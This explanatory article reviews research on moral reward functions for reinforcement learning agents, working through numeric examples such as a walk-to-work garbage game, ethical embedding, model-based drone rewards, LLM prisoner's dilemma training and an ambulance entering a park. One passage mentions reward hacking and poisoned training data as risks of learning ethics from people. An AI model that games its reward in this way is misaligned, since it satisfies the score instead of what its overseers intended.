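# Human preferences and context in moral reward functions for reinforcement learning agents

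## What is a moral reward function, and what do preferences and context mean in it?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it settles on the behaviour that collects the highest total reward. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. A moral reward function is a reward function, or part of one, that somebody writes, or fits to data, to make the agent act ethically as well as effectively.

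To set that number, somebody must decide what counts as a harm, how much a harm matters relative to finishing a task, and whether the answers hold for every person and every situation. In many designs, an engineer decides all of this in advance by picking a few numbers. Other researchers have tried to take into account the preferences of the people the agent serves or affects, and the circumstances in which it acts.

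### One walk to work

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a small game. An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which clears the way at once but hurts any passer-by standing where it lands. Or it can carry the garbage to a bin, which is slow but safe for everyone. The example below adds a middle option to the game and uses illustrative numbers that do not come from it.

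A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the agent, the garbage and the passer-by are. In each state the agent picks an action, such as stepping forward, waiting, throwing or picking up, and the action leads to a new state and a reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and arriving at work gives 10. If the agent throws the garbage at the passer-by, it gets to work in 4 steps, for a total reward of 6. If it waits until the passer-by has gone and then dumps the garbage on the verge, it needs 7 steps, for a total of 3. If it takes the garbage to the bin, it needs 8 steps, for a total of 2.

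Each of these totals is a return, which is all the reward an agent collects over an episode, here one walk to work. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29. The walk-to-work example does not use discounting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well from then on. When the garbage is at the agent's feet, the Q-value is 6 for throwing and 2 for picking up.

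The agent has to learn these figures. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. After each action, it moves that pair's entry slightly towards the reward it just received plus the best Q-value in the new state. Over many walks, the 10 at the end affects the entries for earlier and earlier steps, back to the first. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead.

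An agent trained on this reward throws garbage at people, and the learning has worked perfectly. The usual remedy is to add a moral term:

r = r_task + w·r_moral

The weight w sets how much the moral term counts. In this example, the designer scores hitting the passer-by at −10, littering the verge at −6 and using the bin at 0.

| Policy | Task return | Moral return | Total, w = 0.1 | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 1 |
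|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw at once | 6 | −10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Wait, then litter | 3 | −6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 | −3 |
| Carry to the bin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The best policy changes abruptly at w = 0.4. An agent trained with w = 0.39 throws garbage at the passer-by on every walk, while one trained with w = 0.41 never does. The weight is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the task reward. If the designer later doubles the penalty for each step to make the agent faster, the difference in task reward between throwing and binning grows from 4 to 8, and an agent with w = 0.5 goes back to throwing even though the moral term is unchanged.

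### What makes the second term moral

Nothing in the formula makes a reward function moral. To explain what does, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, use metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how domains such as morality and self-interest are built. On their account, morality needs its own reward function. A policy can then be called morally best or morally right because it maximises that function. An action is right because it is part of such a policy, even if the reward for that single step is negative. Each step towards the bin, for example, has a reward of −1, but all of these steps are part of the best policy when w is above 0.4.

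Knoks and Slavkovik use this requirement to criticise a known experiment in which a Pac-Man agent learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The reward that the algorithm recovered mixed the aims of the game with a penalty for eating ghosts, so no part of it represented morality alone, and they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. This verdict is strict, since the agent did what its makers hoped. But it does give a practical reason to keep r_task and r_moral separate for as long as possible, because an observer who has only their sum cannot tell whether a good score includes a moral failure.

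A separate moral function can still reward absurd things, because finding the best policy for a function doesn't test whether anyone should accept the function. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) made an early case for the whole approach in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They assumed that there is one true ethical reward function, which the agent cannot observe and must learn about. In one deliberately silly test problem, borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is. Baking is worth 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people is worth 3 if killing is. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5 and killing 1.5, while asking a companion and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 2, so the optimal agent asks. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the answer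 is "killing", then killing three people is the morally right thing to do by that reward function.

### Lists of rewards and the options a weighted sum misses

A designer can keep the reward as a list of numbers, one for each objective or value, instead of adding the terms together at once. This is called multi-objective reinforcement learning. Turning the list into a single number is called scalarisation, and the simplest method is a weighted sum.

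Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a self-driving car with three objectives: speed, cost saving and comfort. Its passenger is on a budget, is in no hurry and has a bad back, and so chooses weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. When the car approaches a speed bump, braking yields rewards of −0.4, 0.4 and 2.1, for a weighted sum of −0.04 + 0.2 + 0.84 = 1. Accelerating yields 5, −0.2 and −1, for a weighted sum of 0, so the car should brake. If the passenger were instead late, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, braking would score −0.07 and accelerating 3.88. The scores change only because the passenger's preferences do.

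When nobody knows the weights in advance, it makes sense to compute the set of policies worth choosing from. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. On the walk to work, all three policies in the table are on the front, because each increase in task return lowers the moral return. Carrying the garbage to a more distant bin, for a task return of 1 and a moral return of 0, is not on the front, because using the nearer bin is quicker and just as good morally.

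Yet no weight makes the agent wait and then litter. That policy beats throwing only if w is above 0.75, and it beats the bin only if w is below about 0.17. On a chart of task return against moral return, it lies below the straight line joining its two neighbours, so at any weight one of the neighbours has a higher weighted sum. Deschamps and colleagues call the points that some set of weights can reach a convex coverage set, and they stress that several algorithms said to find the whole front find only this part of it.

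Someone might well want the policy at the point in the dent, and could ask for it by saying "get there as fast as you can, so long as the moral score stays above −7". No weighted sum can express that request, but a rule with a threshold can. So can a rule based on the worst-off party, as in Deschamps and colleagues' example of a delivery truck that must not neglect either of two clients and so maximises the smaller of their two totals.

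A policy can meet a moral threshold on average and still violate it in many individual runs. Suppose the agent tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to throw the garbage or take it to the bin. Its average task return is 4 and its average moral return is −5, which is better on both counts than waiting and littering and clears the threshold of −7. But somebody gets hit on half of all mornings, and it is hard to see why the person struck should be content with the average. Specialists therefore distinguish between applying the rule to the average return over many runs and applying it to each run before averaging. The two always agree for a weighted sum, so a weighted sum also hides the distinction. For a moral threshold, they can give completely different results.

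Weighted sums remain common because the front can be too large to compute and the search becomes much harder with each added objective. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start with separate rewards for the agent's own objective and for ethics, then combine them into one so that ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from it. Their procedure chooses the combination so that the ethical objective takes priority, rather than guessing at w.

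### Machine ethics from above and from below

Research on moral reward functions belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and other machines. Machine ethics overlaps with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, distinguish the two fields by their foundations, with machine ethics relying mostly on moral philosophy and alignment more on consensus among people and on political theory. The boundary is loose, and research on moral rewards falls within both fields.

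Researchers in machine ethics have long classified methods as top-down, bottom-up or hybrid. In a top-down approach, designers encode rules or norms before the agent begins its task. In a bottom-up approach, the agent learns ethical behaviour from experience, examples or people's reactions. A hybrid approach combines the two. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, place these approaches on a continuum and find that most existing work is near its two ends.

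Rules are easy to inspect, and a regulator can check whether a machine obeyed them. But nobody can write a rule for every case, "harm" means different things in different places, and two sound rules can conflict. Tennant and colleagues cite Isaac Asimov's story of a robot that froze because every move threatened to break one law or another, which put its human colleagues in danger. Learning from people handles new cases better and can pick up preferences that nobody knows how to write down. But it needs a great deal of data, which adversaries can poison, and the agent may find ways to score well without doing what anyone meant, which is called reward hacking.

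A moral term such as the one on the walk to work is a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up design. The designer specifies that hitting people is bad, and the agent learns by trial and error how to get to work without doing so. If the moral term comes from recordings of how people treat garbage, the design is closer to bottom-up, though the label matters less than who supplied the moral content.

### Whose preferences

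The values in a moral reward function usually come from the designer, an expert or the user. The designer can write them down directly. An expert can demonstrate good conduct or judge the agent's attempts, and an algorithm can fit a reward function to that evidence. The user, the person the agent serves, can say or show what matters to them.

A preference, in this literature, is a person's ranking of outcomes, actions or values. People may state it outright, reveal it through what they do, or express it gradually by choosing between pairs of options. A preference can change the weights on the objectives or the moral term, r_moral, itself. The passenger with the bad back took the three objectives as given and supplied only the weights. A person who says that leaving litter on the verge is not wrong is changing r_moral. Setting only the weights gives a person less influence, because the designer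 still decides what the objectives are.

The second test problem of Abel and colleagues shows how closely preferences and context can interact. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short route leads through the flames and has a 0.7 probability of destroying the robot. The long route avoids the flames but takes more time, with a small risk that the object burns before the robot reaches it. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. It can ask, but asking reduces its reward by 0.5. In a fire, the published value of the short route is 6.5 if the person prefers the object and −11 if the person prefers the robot, while the value of the long route is 5.7 in both cases. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire.

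Their own figures support this only for some starting beliefs. Asking is worth 0.3 more than taking the long route if the answer is "the object" and 0.5 less if the answer is "the robot". Asking is therefore better only when the robot thinks it more than 62.5 per cent likely that the user prefers the object. At even odds, taking the long route without asking is worth 5.7 and asking is worth 5.6. The designer's numbers thus determine whether the robot ever asks about the user's preference.

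In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 hits. Screening for relevance and removing duplicates left 62 papers, and a stricter filter left 48 for the focused review. The most common approach was to change the reward function, which 22 papers did, while 8 changed the policy and a handful changed something else. The reviewers could identify whose ethics the agent should follow in only 14 papers. The source was the designer, developer or researcher in four papers, an expert or demonstrator in three, a team of humans and machines in three, a cooperating human in two, and the user in two.

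These counts involve some judgement, because the reviewers had to infer many details missing from the papers, and their search predates most work that uses language models as moral judges. Even so, the imbalance is too large to be explained by how the reviewers classified the papers. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods shaped by their developers' moral sensitivities, and ask researchers at least to declare their assumptions. They are not sure that letting users choose would solve the problem, because it shifts responsibility from the developer to the user, and a product that needs a lot of moral configuration may be tiresome to use.

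### Three things called context

Researchers can mean different things when they say a moral reward should depend on context, and each meaning requires a different fix.

Context most often means the features of the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik describe someone deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is morally relevant, but the doctors' brown eyes and average height of 179 centimetres are not. Features can also change how much other considerations count. A promise to meet a friend for dinner is a reason to go, but a child drowning on the way outweighs it. In reinforcement learning, the state has to include such features. If it does not record whether anyone is standing beside the path, then throwing garbage at a person and throwing it onto empty ground are the same action in the same state, and no choice of w will separate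 them.

Context can also mean who the user is. One recommender system in the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed withholds certain films from underage viewers but not from adults. Deschamps and colleagues mention a fleet of driverless taxis that has to adapt to each customer. In such cases the weights, or the moral term itself, must vary with the person. The two meanings of context can overlap, because one person's preferences also change with the situation. A car owner who normally wants a cheap and gentle ride may want only speed in an emergency. A profile that the car stored last month would then be wrong for that journey, even though it accurately recorded what the owner normally wants.

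The last meaning of context is what a person knew when giving feedback. A rater might watch two short clips of the agent clearing its path and pick the one in which it throws garbage at a passer-by, because that is quicker and the passer-by is out of frame. An algorithm that fits a reward to this choice will treat it as approval of throwing garbage at people. To correct the mistake, the algorithm would need a record of what the clips showed. A richer state for the agent or a separate set of weights for this rater would not help, because the rater's values did not cause the mistake.

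## What goes wrong when the designer alone sets the moral reward?

On the walk to work, the designer scored hitting the passer-by at −10 and littering the verge at −6. Both numbers are based only on the designer's sense of proportion, as are many published moral rewards. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, illustrate the problem with a drone that delivers medical supplies. If its reward function deducts 10 points for a one-minute delay, it is unclear why the penalty should be 10 rather than 50, or whether it would work in a different environment.

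### Numbers found by trial and error

A hand-set reward function lists cases and assigns a constant to each, such as −10 for a collision and −50 for a collision involving a child. The programmer has to think of every case that matters and put a number on it. Usually this means guessing the numbers, training an agent, watching what it does and adjusting them. Rigley and colleagues cite driverless-car papers whose penalties for a collision run from −10 to −1,000. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward function for a grid of only sixteen squares.

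The spread in collision penalties is a smaller problem than it looks, because the size of a penalty depends on the scale of the other rewards. For the same reason, nobody can look up the right number. Trial and error is circular, because the programmer adjusts the penalty until the agent's behaviour looks right to the programmer.

Rigley and colleagues propose "modelled ethics", which takes reward values from mathematical models that specialists already use. An ecologist deciding whether to cull an invasive species consults a population model, so a machine facing the same decision should train on that model too. They tested the idea with simulated drones in three domains, using five 20-by-20 grids per domain. On each grid they compared one model-based reward with five hand-set ones, for a total of 90 experiments.

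| Drone's task | Model behind the reward | Best hand-set numbers | Result for the model-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop aid in a disaster area | Formulas predicting lives lost, people affected and damage costs | 10 for a badly hit square, 100 for arriving, −1 otherwise | Relieved more total damage than the hand-set average on 4 of 5 grids, and more damage per square on 3 of 5 |
| Cross a game reserve | Equations for predator and prey populations | −50 for scaring wildlife away, 10 for arriving | No disturbance on any grid; the hand-set rewards led to significantly more |
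| Deliver a defibrillator | Survival curve for cardiac arrest | −1 for every step | Better than the hand-set average, equal to the best hand-set reward |

The defibrillator reward is the easiest to follow. It uses a published formula for the patient's expected survival rate:

ESR(t) = 0.549 · t^(−0.584)

Here t is the time in minutes from the drone's square to the patient, including one minute for packing the drone and setting up the defibrillator. The formula gives a survival rate of about 55 per cent at one minute, 37 per cent at two, 14.3 per cent at ten and 13.5 per cent at eleven. Survival therefore falls by 18 percentage points in the second minute and by less than one in the eleventh, whereas a flat penalty of −10 per minute is the same for both. The reward for entering a square is its survival rate minus the highest rate on the grid. This keeps the reward at or below zero, so the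 drone gains nothing by circling near the patient. The drone receives a reward of 50 when it arrives.

Despite this detail, the curve did no better than a penalty of −1 for every step, because both rewards favour the shortest route when there is only one patient. The shape of the curve would matter if the drone had to choose between patients.

The wildlife result is more impressive, since agents with hand-set rewards often scared animals away even though those rewards penalised doing so. The population model and the programmer's rule also marked different squares as harmful, because the model tracks how a change in one species affects another. The disaster results were mixed, and the best hand-set reward beat the model on some grids.

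The design of the comparison somewhat favours the models. A single programmer wrote all the hand-set rewards, which Rigley and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also scored the disaster and defibrillator agents with the same formulas that had supplied the model-based rewards, so the model-based agents were unlikely to do badly. It is safer to conclude that the hand-set rewards were inconsistent, because one person choosing a few plausible numbers for one task produced agents whose results often differed widely, to a degree that depended on the grid.

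### What a survival curve leaves undecided

Rigley and colleagues describe their approach as "cutting out the error-prone middle human", but people still choose the moral principles, and the models only turn them into numbers. They have a good case for this limited use of models. A patient in cardiac arrest is better off with a drone trained on survival data than with one trained on a programmer's hunch about delays. Polling the drone's users would not help either, since most of them don't know the survival curve.

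The models still leave many decisions to people. For disasters, Rigley and colleagues multiply lives lost, people affected and damage costs together, assuming the three are equally important. Predicted damage costs rise with an area's GDP, while the predicted numbers of deaths and people affected fall. Whether expensive property should attract aid in the same way as endangered lives is a moral question that can't be settled with disaster data. For healthcare, they list four principles: do no harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy and treat everyone equally. The survival curve covers the first two, but a patient who has refused resuscitation would get the same reward function as everyone else.

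The designer still sets some of the numbers by hand. All three model-based rewards give 50 for arriving, a large value compared with the survival term, which never takes more than 0.55 off the reward for a single step. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must choose the arrival reward and select the model with care.

### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

A perfect survival model would not determine how much weight ethics should have against the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate that weight with a procedure called ethical embedding, which they demonstrate on the public civility game, on which the walk to work is based. In their version, the agent receives a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step, and the passer-by has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start.

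They first define a moral value as a set of norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige actions, paired with a score between −1 and 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. They need both because some acts are good without being anybody's duty (philosophers call these supererogatory). For civility, the only norm prohibits hitting the passer-by. Taking the garbage to the bin scores 1 and hitting the passer-by scores −1. Throwing the garbage aside when nobody is in the way remains permitted.

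Under this definition, each breach of a norm gives a reward of −1. Each praiseworthy action gives a reward equal to its score, and everything else gives 0, including conduct that is blameworthy but permitted. The ethical reward is the sum of the penalties and the rewards for praiseworthy actions, and it replaces r_moral in the formula for the walk to work. To find w, an algorithm first computes every policy that is optimal for at least one positive weight. This game has three such policies. Their returns are small because the discount factor is 0.7, which reduces an arrival reward of 20 five steps away to 3.4.

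| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last step uses only the two policies with the highest ethical returns. The Ethical policy beats the Regimented one when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, that is, when w exceeds 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted to change the agent's original environment as little as possible, so they chose a weight just above this threshold, 7.1. They then trained an agent with ordinary Q-learning, and its returns settled at those of the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

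This procedure makes the designer's scores much less arbitrary. If the designer had given the bin 0.5 instead of 1, the ethical returns of the Regimented and Ethical policies would halve and the threshold would rise to 14, but the agent would then behave as before. A designer who doubles the penalty for each step can also rerun the calculation, rather than discovering that the old weight no longer works after a passer-by is injured.

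### What the guarantee covers

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the method works under stated conditions. In a finite environment with one moral value, every policy that is optimal for the combined reward obeys all the norms and earns the most reward possible for praiseworthy acts. It also achieves the best task return among the policies that do both. The guarantee needs to cover every optimal policy because an agent that could score equally well by misbehaving might do so.

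The proof assumes that such a policy exists. This excludes environments where breaking a norm can lead to a higher total reward. For example, if breaking a norm once made two praiseworthy acts possible, the agent would lose 1 and gain 2. The norms must also never contradict one another, which rules out dilemmas. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this exclusion by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that decides wrongly does no more harm than a person would. Even if that is right, the people affected may care a great deal about which option the machine takes. Finally, the agent needs a learning algorithm that finds the optimal policy.

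Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the same act can be blameless in one country and prohibited in another. Yet their scoring function takes only the action as input, and the state determines only whether that action is available. The designer therefore has to build context into the list of actions, as in the game, where "hit" is a separate action from throwing the garbage aside. This is manageable with one passer-by and one piece of garbage, but it becomes harder when many features of a situation change what an act means.

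Ethical embedding has no step for consulting users, so it cannot pick up their unwritten preferences, an ability that Tennant and colleagues count in favour of learning from people. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) compares it with a system by Chaput that sorts dilemmas into types, asks the user about them and learns that user's preferences. Chaput's system keeps the same ethical framework for everybody but settles conflicts according to each user's preferences.

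Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues would reply that this is deliberate. They hold that values are more than preferences over actions, and that an agent that learns by watching people picks up their habits, good or bad. A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, even if its owner would like it to. The reply is persuasive for norms of that kind, but less so for the praiseworthiness scores, because reasonable people differ about how far out of its way an agent should go.

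### Larger worlds and more than one value

Some of the same researchers have since relaxed the technical assumptions. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, say that the earlier methods depended on agents that could observe everything and on learning algorithms that reliably reached the optimum. Their new method works in a game with more than 10^64 states. It first trains a reference policy that puts ethics strictly ahead of the task. It then uses binary search to find roughly the smallest weight at which trained agents come close to the reference policy's ethical return.

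The game has five agents, each of which needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85 per cent of their attempts to gather an apple and inefficient ones in 15 per cent. Agents can donate apples to a shared box. The moral value is beneficence, so an agent that already has enough apples earns 0.7 for donating one and loses 1 for taking one from the box. With two efficient agents, the search settled on a weight of 2.5, and the whole population survived in 100 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent when agents were trained without any ethical reward. With four efficient agents, it settled on about 1.72, and everyone survived in 98 per cent of runs, compared with 66 per cent without the ethical reward.

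These two weights illustrate why it is hard to pick a number by hand. The moral value, the scores and the rules of the game were identical, and only the mix of agents changed. Yet 2.34 was found to be too low for the population with two efficient agents, so a designer who reused 1.72 there would have set the weight much too low. Weights of 5 or more were too high, because they reduced the agents' own returns and added very little ethical return. Finding a good weight took seven training runs for each version of the game. The proof also no longer applies, because the deep learning methods are not guaranteed to find the optimum.

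Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give too little attention to one result. In the version with four efficient agents, the fifth agent, which the others were meant to help, did considerably worse after training than under the reference policy, with its own return averaging −18.1 rather than −7.9. The efficient agents had become quicker at gathering apples and left fewer for the agent that most needed them. That agent still nearly always survived, so the survival rate barely reflects the change.

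The approach also fixes the priorities permanently. Once the designer has combined the two rewards, anyone who later trains an agent in that environment cannot weight them separately. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues intend this, because they expect third parties with unknown priorities to use such environments. It prevents a careless company from reducing the weight of the ethical reward, but it also prevents a hospital or a household from making an adjustment that everyone concerned would welcome.

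The need for outside input is clearer when an agent has several moral values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to such an agent. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement stands for the vehicle's own objective. They report that the vehicle's ethical behaviour depends on how these values are ordered. Somebody has to supply that order before the calculation can begin, and a passenger with a bad back would choose a different order from one who is late.

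Rigley and colleagues cite a forerunner of that work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), as an example of programmers setting punishments by intuition. This criticism has some merit if it is about the scores attached to each action, but it doesn't account for the distinctive feature of ethical embedding, which is that an algorithm works out the weight.

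### Explicit moral rewards for language models

The best case for designer-set rewards comes from training language models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games where the moral choice conflicted with the player's interest. No model behaved morally throughout, and lapses were common in the prisoner's dilemma and when the opponent's behaviour was questionable. The models are now old (GPT-4o-mini did best), but the result suggests a reason to train models directly on moral principles.

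In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote moral principles into the reward as formulas. Their training game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the opponent does, a player gets 1 more in that round by defecting, yet each gets less when both defect than when both cooperate.

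Tennant and colleagues turned two ethical theories into rewards for this game. The deontological reward is based on duty. It is −3 when the agent defects against an opponent who cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward is based on consequences and is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator produces a total of 6 and defecting produces 4. Against a defector, cooperating produces 4 and defecting produces 2. A utilitarian agent should therefore always cooperate, while a deontological agent has a duty to cooperate only with opponents who have just cooperated.

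They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, for 1,000 episodes, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The model learned strategies that matched the moral rewards. Models that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when the reward changed to a moral one. Some of the learned strategies also carried over to four other games not used in training.

Setting the reward this way has advantages. Anyone can read the formula and see which principle the agent trained on, whereas a reward fitted to thousands of human ratings contains principles that nobody wrote down. The designer doesn't need to pay raters, and the formula is short enough that a critic can say precisely what is wrong with it.

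The agents' training did not fully transfer to other games. The utilitarian agent kept cooperating in a game where cooperation was the wrong choice by utilitarian standards, which suggests that it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. Some agents failed when the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the models generalise, and that training on the choice alone leaves their reasoning opaque. Its own designer-written rewards, which also cover the reasoning, raised a model's score for alignment with deontological ethics by 0.450 to 0.657. They failed for virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it and is hard to turn into a reward because it is hard to state as a rule or a sum.

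The designer also has to choose the size of the penalty. If the deontological reward is the agent's only reward, a penalty of any size works, because the agent gains nothing by defecting. If the agent also receives its game payoff, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from defecting. With the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 1 in that round, so a penalty of 3 is more than enough. If the payoff for betrayal rises from 4 to 10, the gain becomes 7, and a penalty of 3 is far too small. Tennant and colleagues sensibly tried several penalty sizes, but their results settle the choice only for the game they tested.

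In their earlier survey of the field, Tennant and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of who should choose between the two theories. They treat the values as interchangeable parts that a user could put in. Their follow-up, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), proposes combining pre-defined moral rewards with learned reward models, so even the strongest advocates of explicit rewards do not expect them to be enough by themselves.

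### Wrong numbers, wrong values and unchosen values

Critics of designer-set rewards tend to treat three separate problems as one. Each problem needs a different fix, and a reward can have any one of them without the others.

The simplest fault is setting the wrong numbers in the reward. The designer's principle is sound, but the numbers don't produce the conduct it calls for. For example, a designer who wants the civil policy but sets the weight at 6 gets an agent that obeys the norm and does little more. Domain models, ethical embedding and binary search all help with this fault, and none of them requires asking people about their preferences.

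Calculating the reward more accurately doesn't correct the designer's values. A designer might believe that civility means clearing the path quickly, and so reward throwing the garbage aside and leave out the norm against hitting people. The theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee an agent that throws garbage at passers-by. Such mistakes are easiest to catch when the designer has written the values down. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most papers in their review never state their ethics explicitly, so they had to classify them by rules of thumb, counting a paper as consequentialist if it mentioned no rules or norms. They also suspect that deontological and consequentialist designs dominate partly because these theories are easier to code, which is a poor reason for an agent to follow them.

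A designer can give an agent defensible values that its owner never chose. When the two agents from the prisoner's dilemma face an opponent who always defects, the utilitarian agent keeps cooperating because a total payoff of 4 is better than 2, and its owner gets nothing each round. The deontological agent is free to defect in return and can collect 1 each round. Serious philosophers have defended both theories, and both formulas do what their designers intended, but the money is the owner's and the owner chose neither theory. Asking owners which values they want would fix this, though an owner who answers "take whatever you can get" has chosen a value that the opponent has good reason to reject.

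## Why can one reward for an act not serve every situation?

Even if an owner has chosen every value the agent should follow, the reward can be wrong if it assigns an act the same number in every situation. For example, a penalty for driving through a park makes sense for a laundry van but not for an ambulance on its way to an injured walker.

### The missing-feature argument

Let s stand for everything about a situation, a for an act, and o(s) for the features of the situation that the reward function takes as input. The reward for the act is then R(o(s), a). Suppose that two situations, s₁ and s₂, differ only in a feature that o leaves out. Then o(s₁) = o(s₂), and therefore:

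R(o(s₁), a) = R(o(s₂), a)

If an act deserves a reward of −10 in one situation and 20 in another, any single reward for it will be wrong in at least one of them. A reward of 5, for example, would be wrong by 15 in both.

More training cannot fix this, because training changes the agent's policy or the numbers inside a learned reward, but not o. If a designer fits R to people's verdicts on vans and ambulances without recording which was which, R will give both groups the same number, and extra verdicts will only bring that number closer to the average of the two.

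This argument fails if another feature in o can stand in for the missing one. It also matters only when the difference in reward would change the best choice. If driving in deserved −10 in one case and −5 in the other, and staying out deserved 0, the agent should stay out both times, so a shared reward for driving in would do no harm.

### An ambulance at the park gate

Philosophers of law have debated how to read rules for about sixty years, often using a ban on vehicles in a park as their example. According to *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020), followers of H. L. A. Hart think a rule's text is at least sometimes enough to settle whether the rule covers a case, while followers of Lon Fuller think nobody can understand a rule apart from its purpose. In the version used in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025), the ban exists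 because vehicles endanger pedestrians, and whoever wrote it did not foresee that someone inside the park might need an ambulance.

Suppose a hospital's driverless vehicle serves as an ambulance in emergencies and otherwise carries linen. The reward for driving into the park is −10 on a linen run and 20 in an emergency, and the reward for staying out is 0. The vehicle cannot tell which kind of run it is on. If 10 per cent of runs are emergencies, the average reward for entering is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 20 = −7, so the vehicle learns never to enter. If 40 per cent are emergencies, the average is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2, so it learns to enter every time.

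| Share of runs that are emergencies | Average reward for entering | What the blind agent learns | Its reward per run | Reward per run for an agent that can observe emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7 | Never enter | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | Always enter | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 17 | Always enter | 17 | 18 |

The agent switches behavior when a third of runs are emergencies, which is also where it loses the most by not being able to tell the situations apart, about 6.7 per run. Below that point it leaves every injured person without an ambulance, and above it, it drives every load of linen across the grass. The switch depends on how often emergencies happened to occur in training, not on any change in the ethics of driving through a park, so the agent's behavior may be wrong for a town where emergencies are more or less common.

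Adjusting the rewards does not help either. To stop the vehicle from abandoning patients, a designer might raise the reward for an emergency entry from 20 to 100. With 10 per cent emergencies, the average reward for entering is then 1, so the vehicle also drives through the park when it is carrying linen.

An agent that cannot observe whether a run is an emergency can recover part of the loss by using a feature that correlates with emergencies. Suppose the vehicle knows whether the dispatcher asked for top speed, which happens in 90 per cent of emergencies and 5 per cent of linen runs. If 10 per cent of runs are emergencies, an agent that enters only on such requests averages a reward of 0.09 × 20 − 0.045 × 10 = 1.35 per run, compared with 2 for an agent that can observe the emergency.

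A designer might also redefine the act, as the public civility game does with hitting a passer-by, and give "enter in an emergency" its own reward. This still requires the missing feature, because the vehicle must be able to tell which of the two actions it is about to take.

### Features the agent lacks and features the reward ignores

Two faults can keep a moral feature from affecting what an agent does. The agent may not observe the feature, as with the hospital vehicle, even though its trainers know about each emergency and reward it accordingly. Or the agent may observe the feature, but the reward may not depend on it. If the vehicle can read "emergency" on its screen but gets −10 every time it enters the park, it will correctly learn that the word makes no difference to its reward, and it will stay out of the park however common emergencies are.

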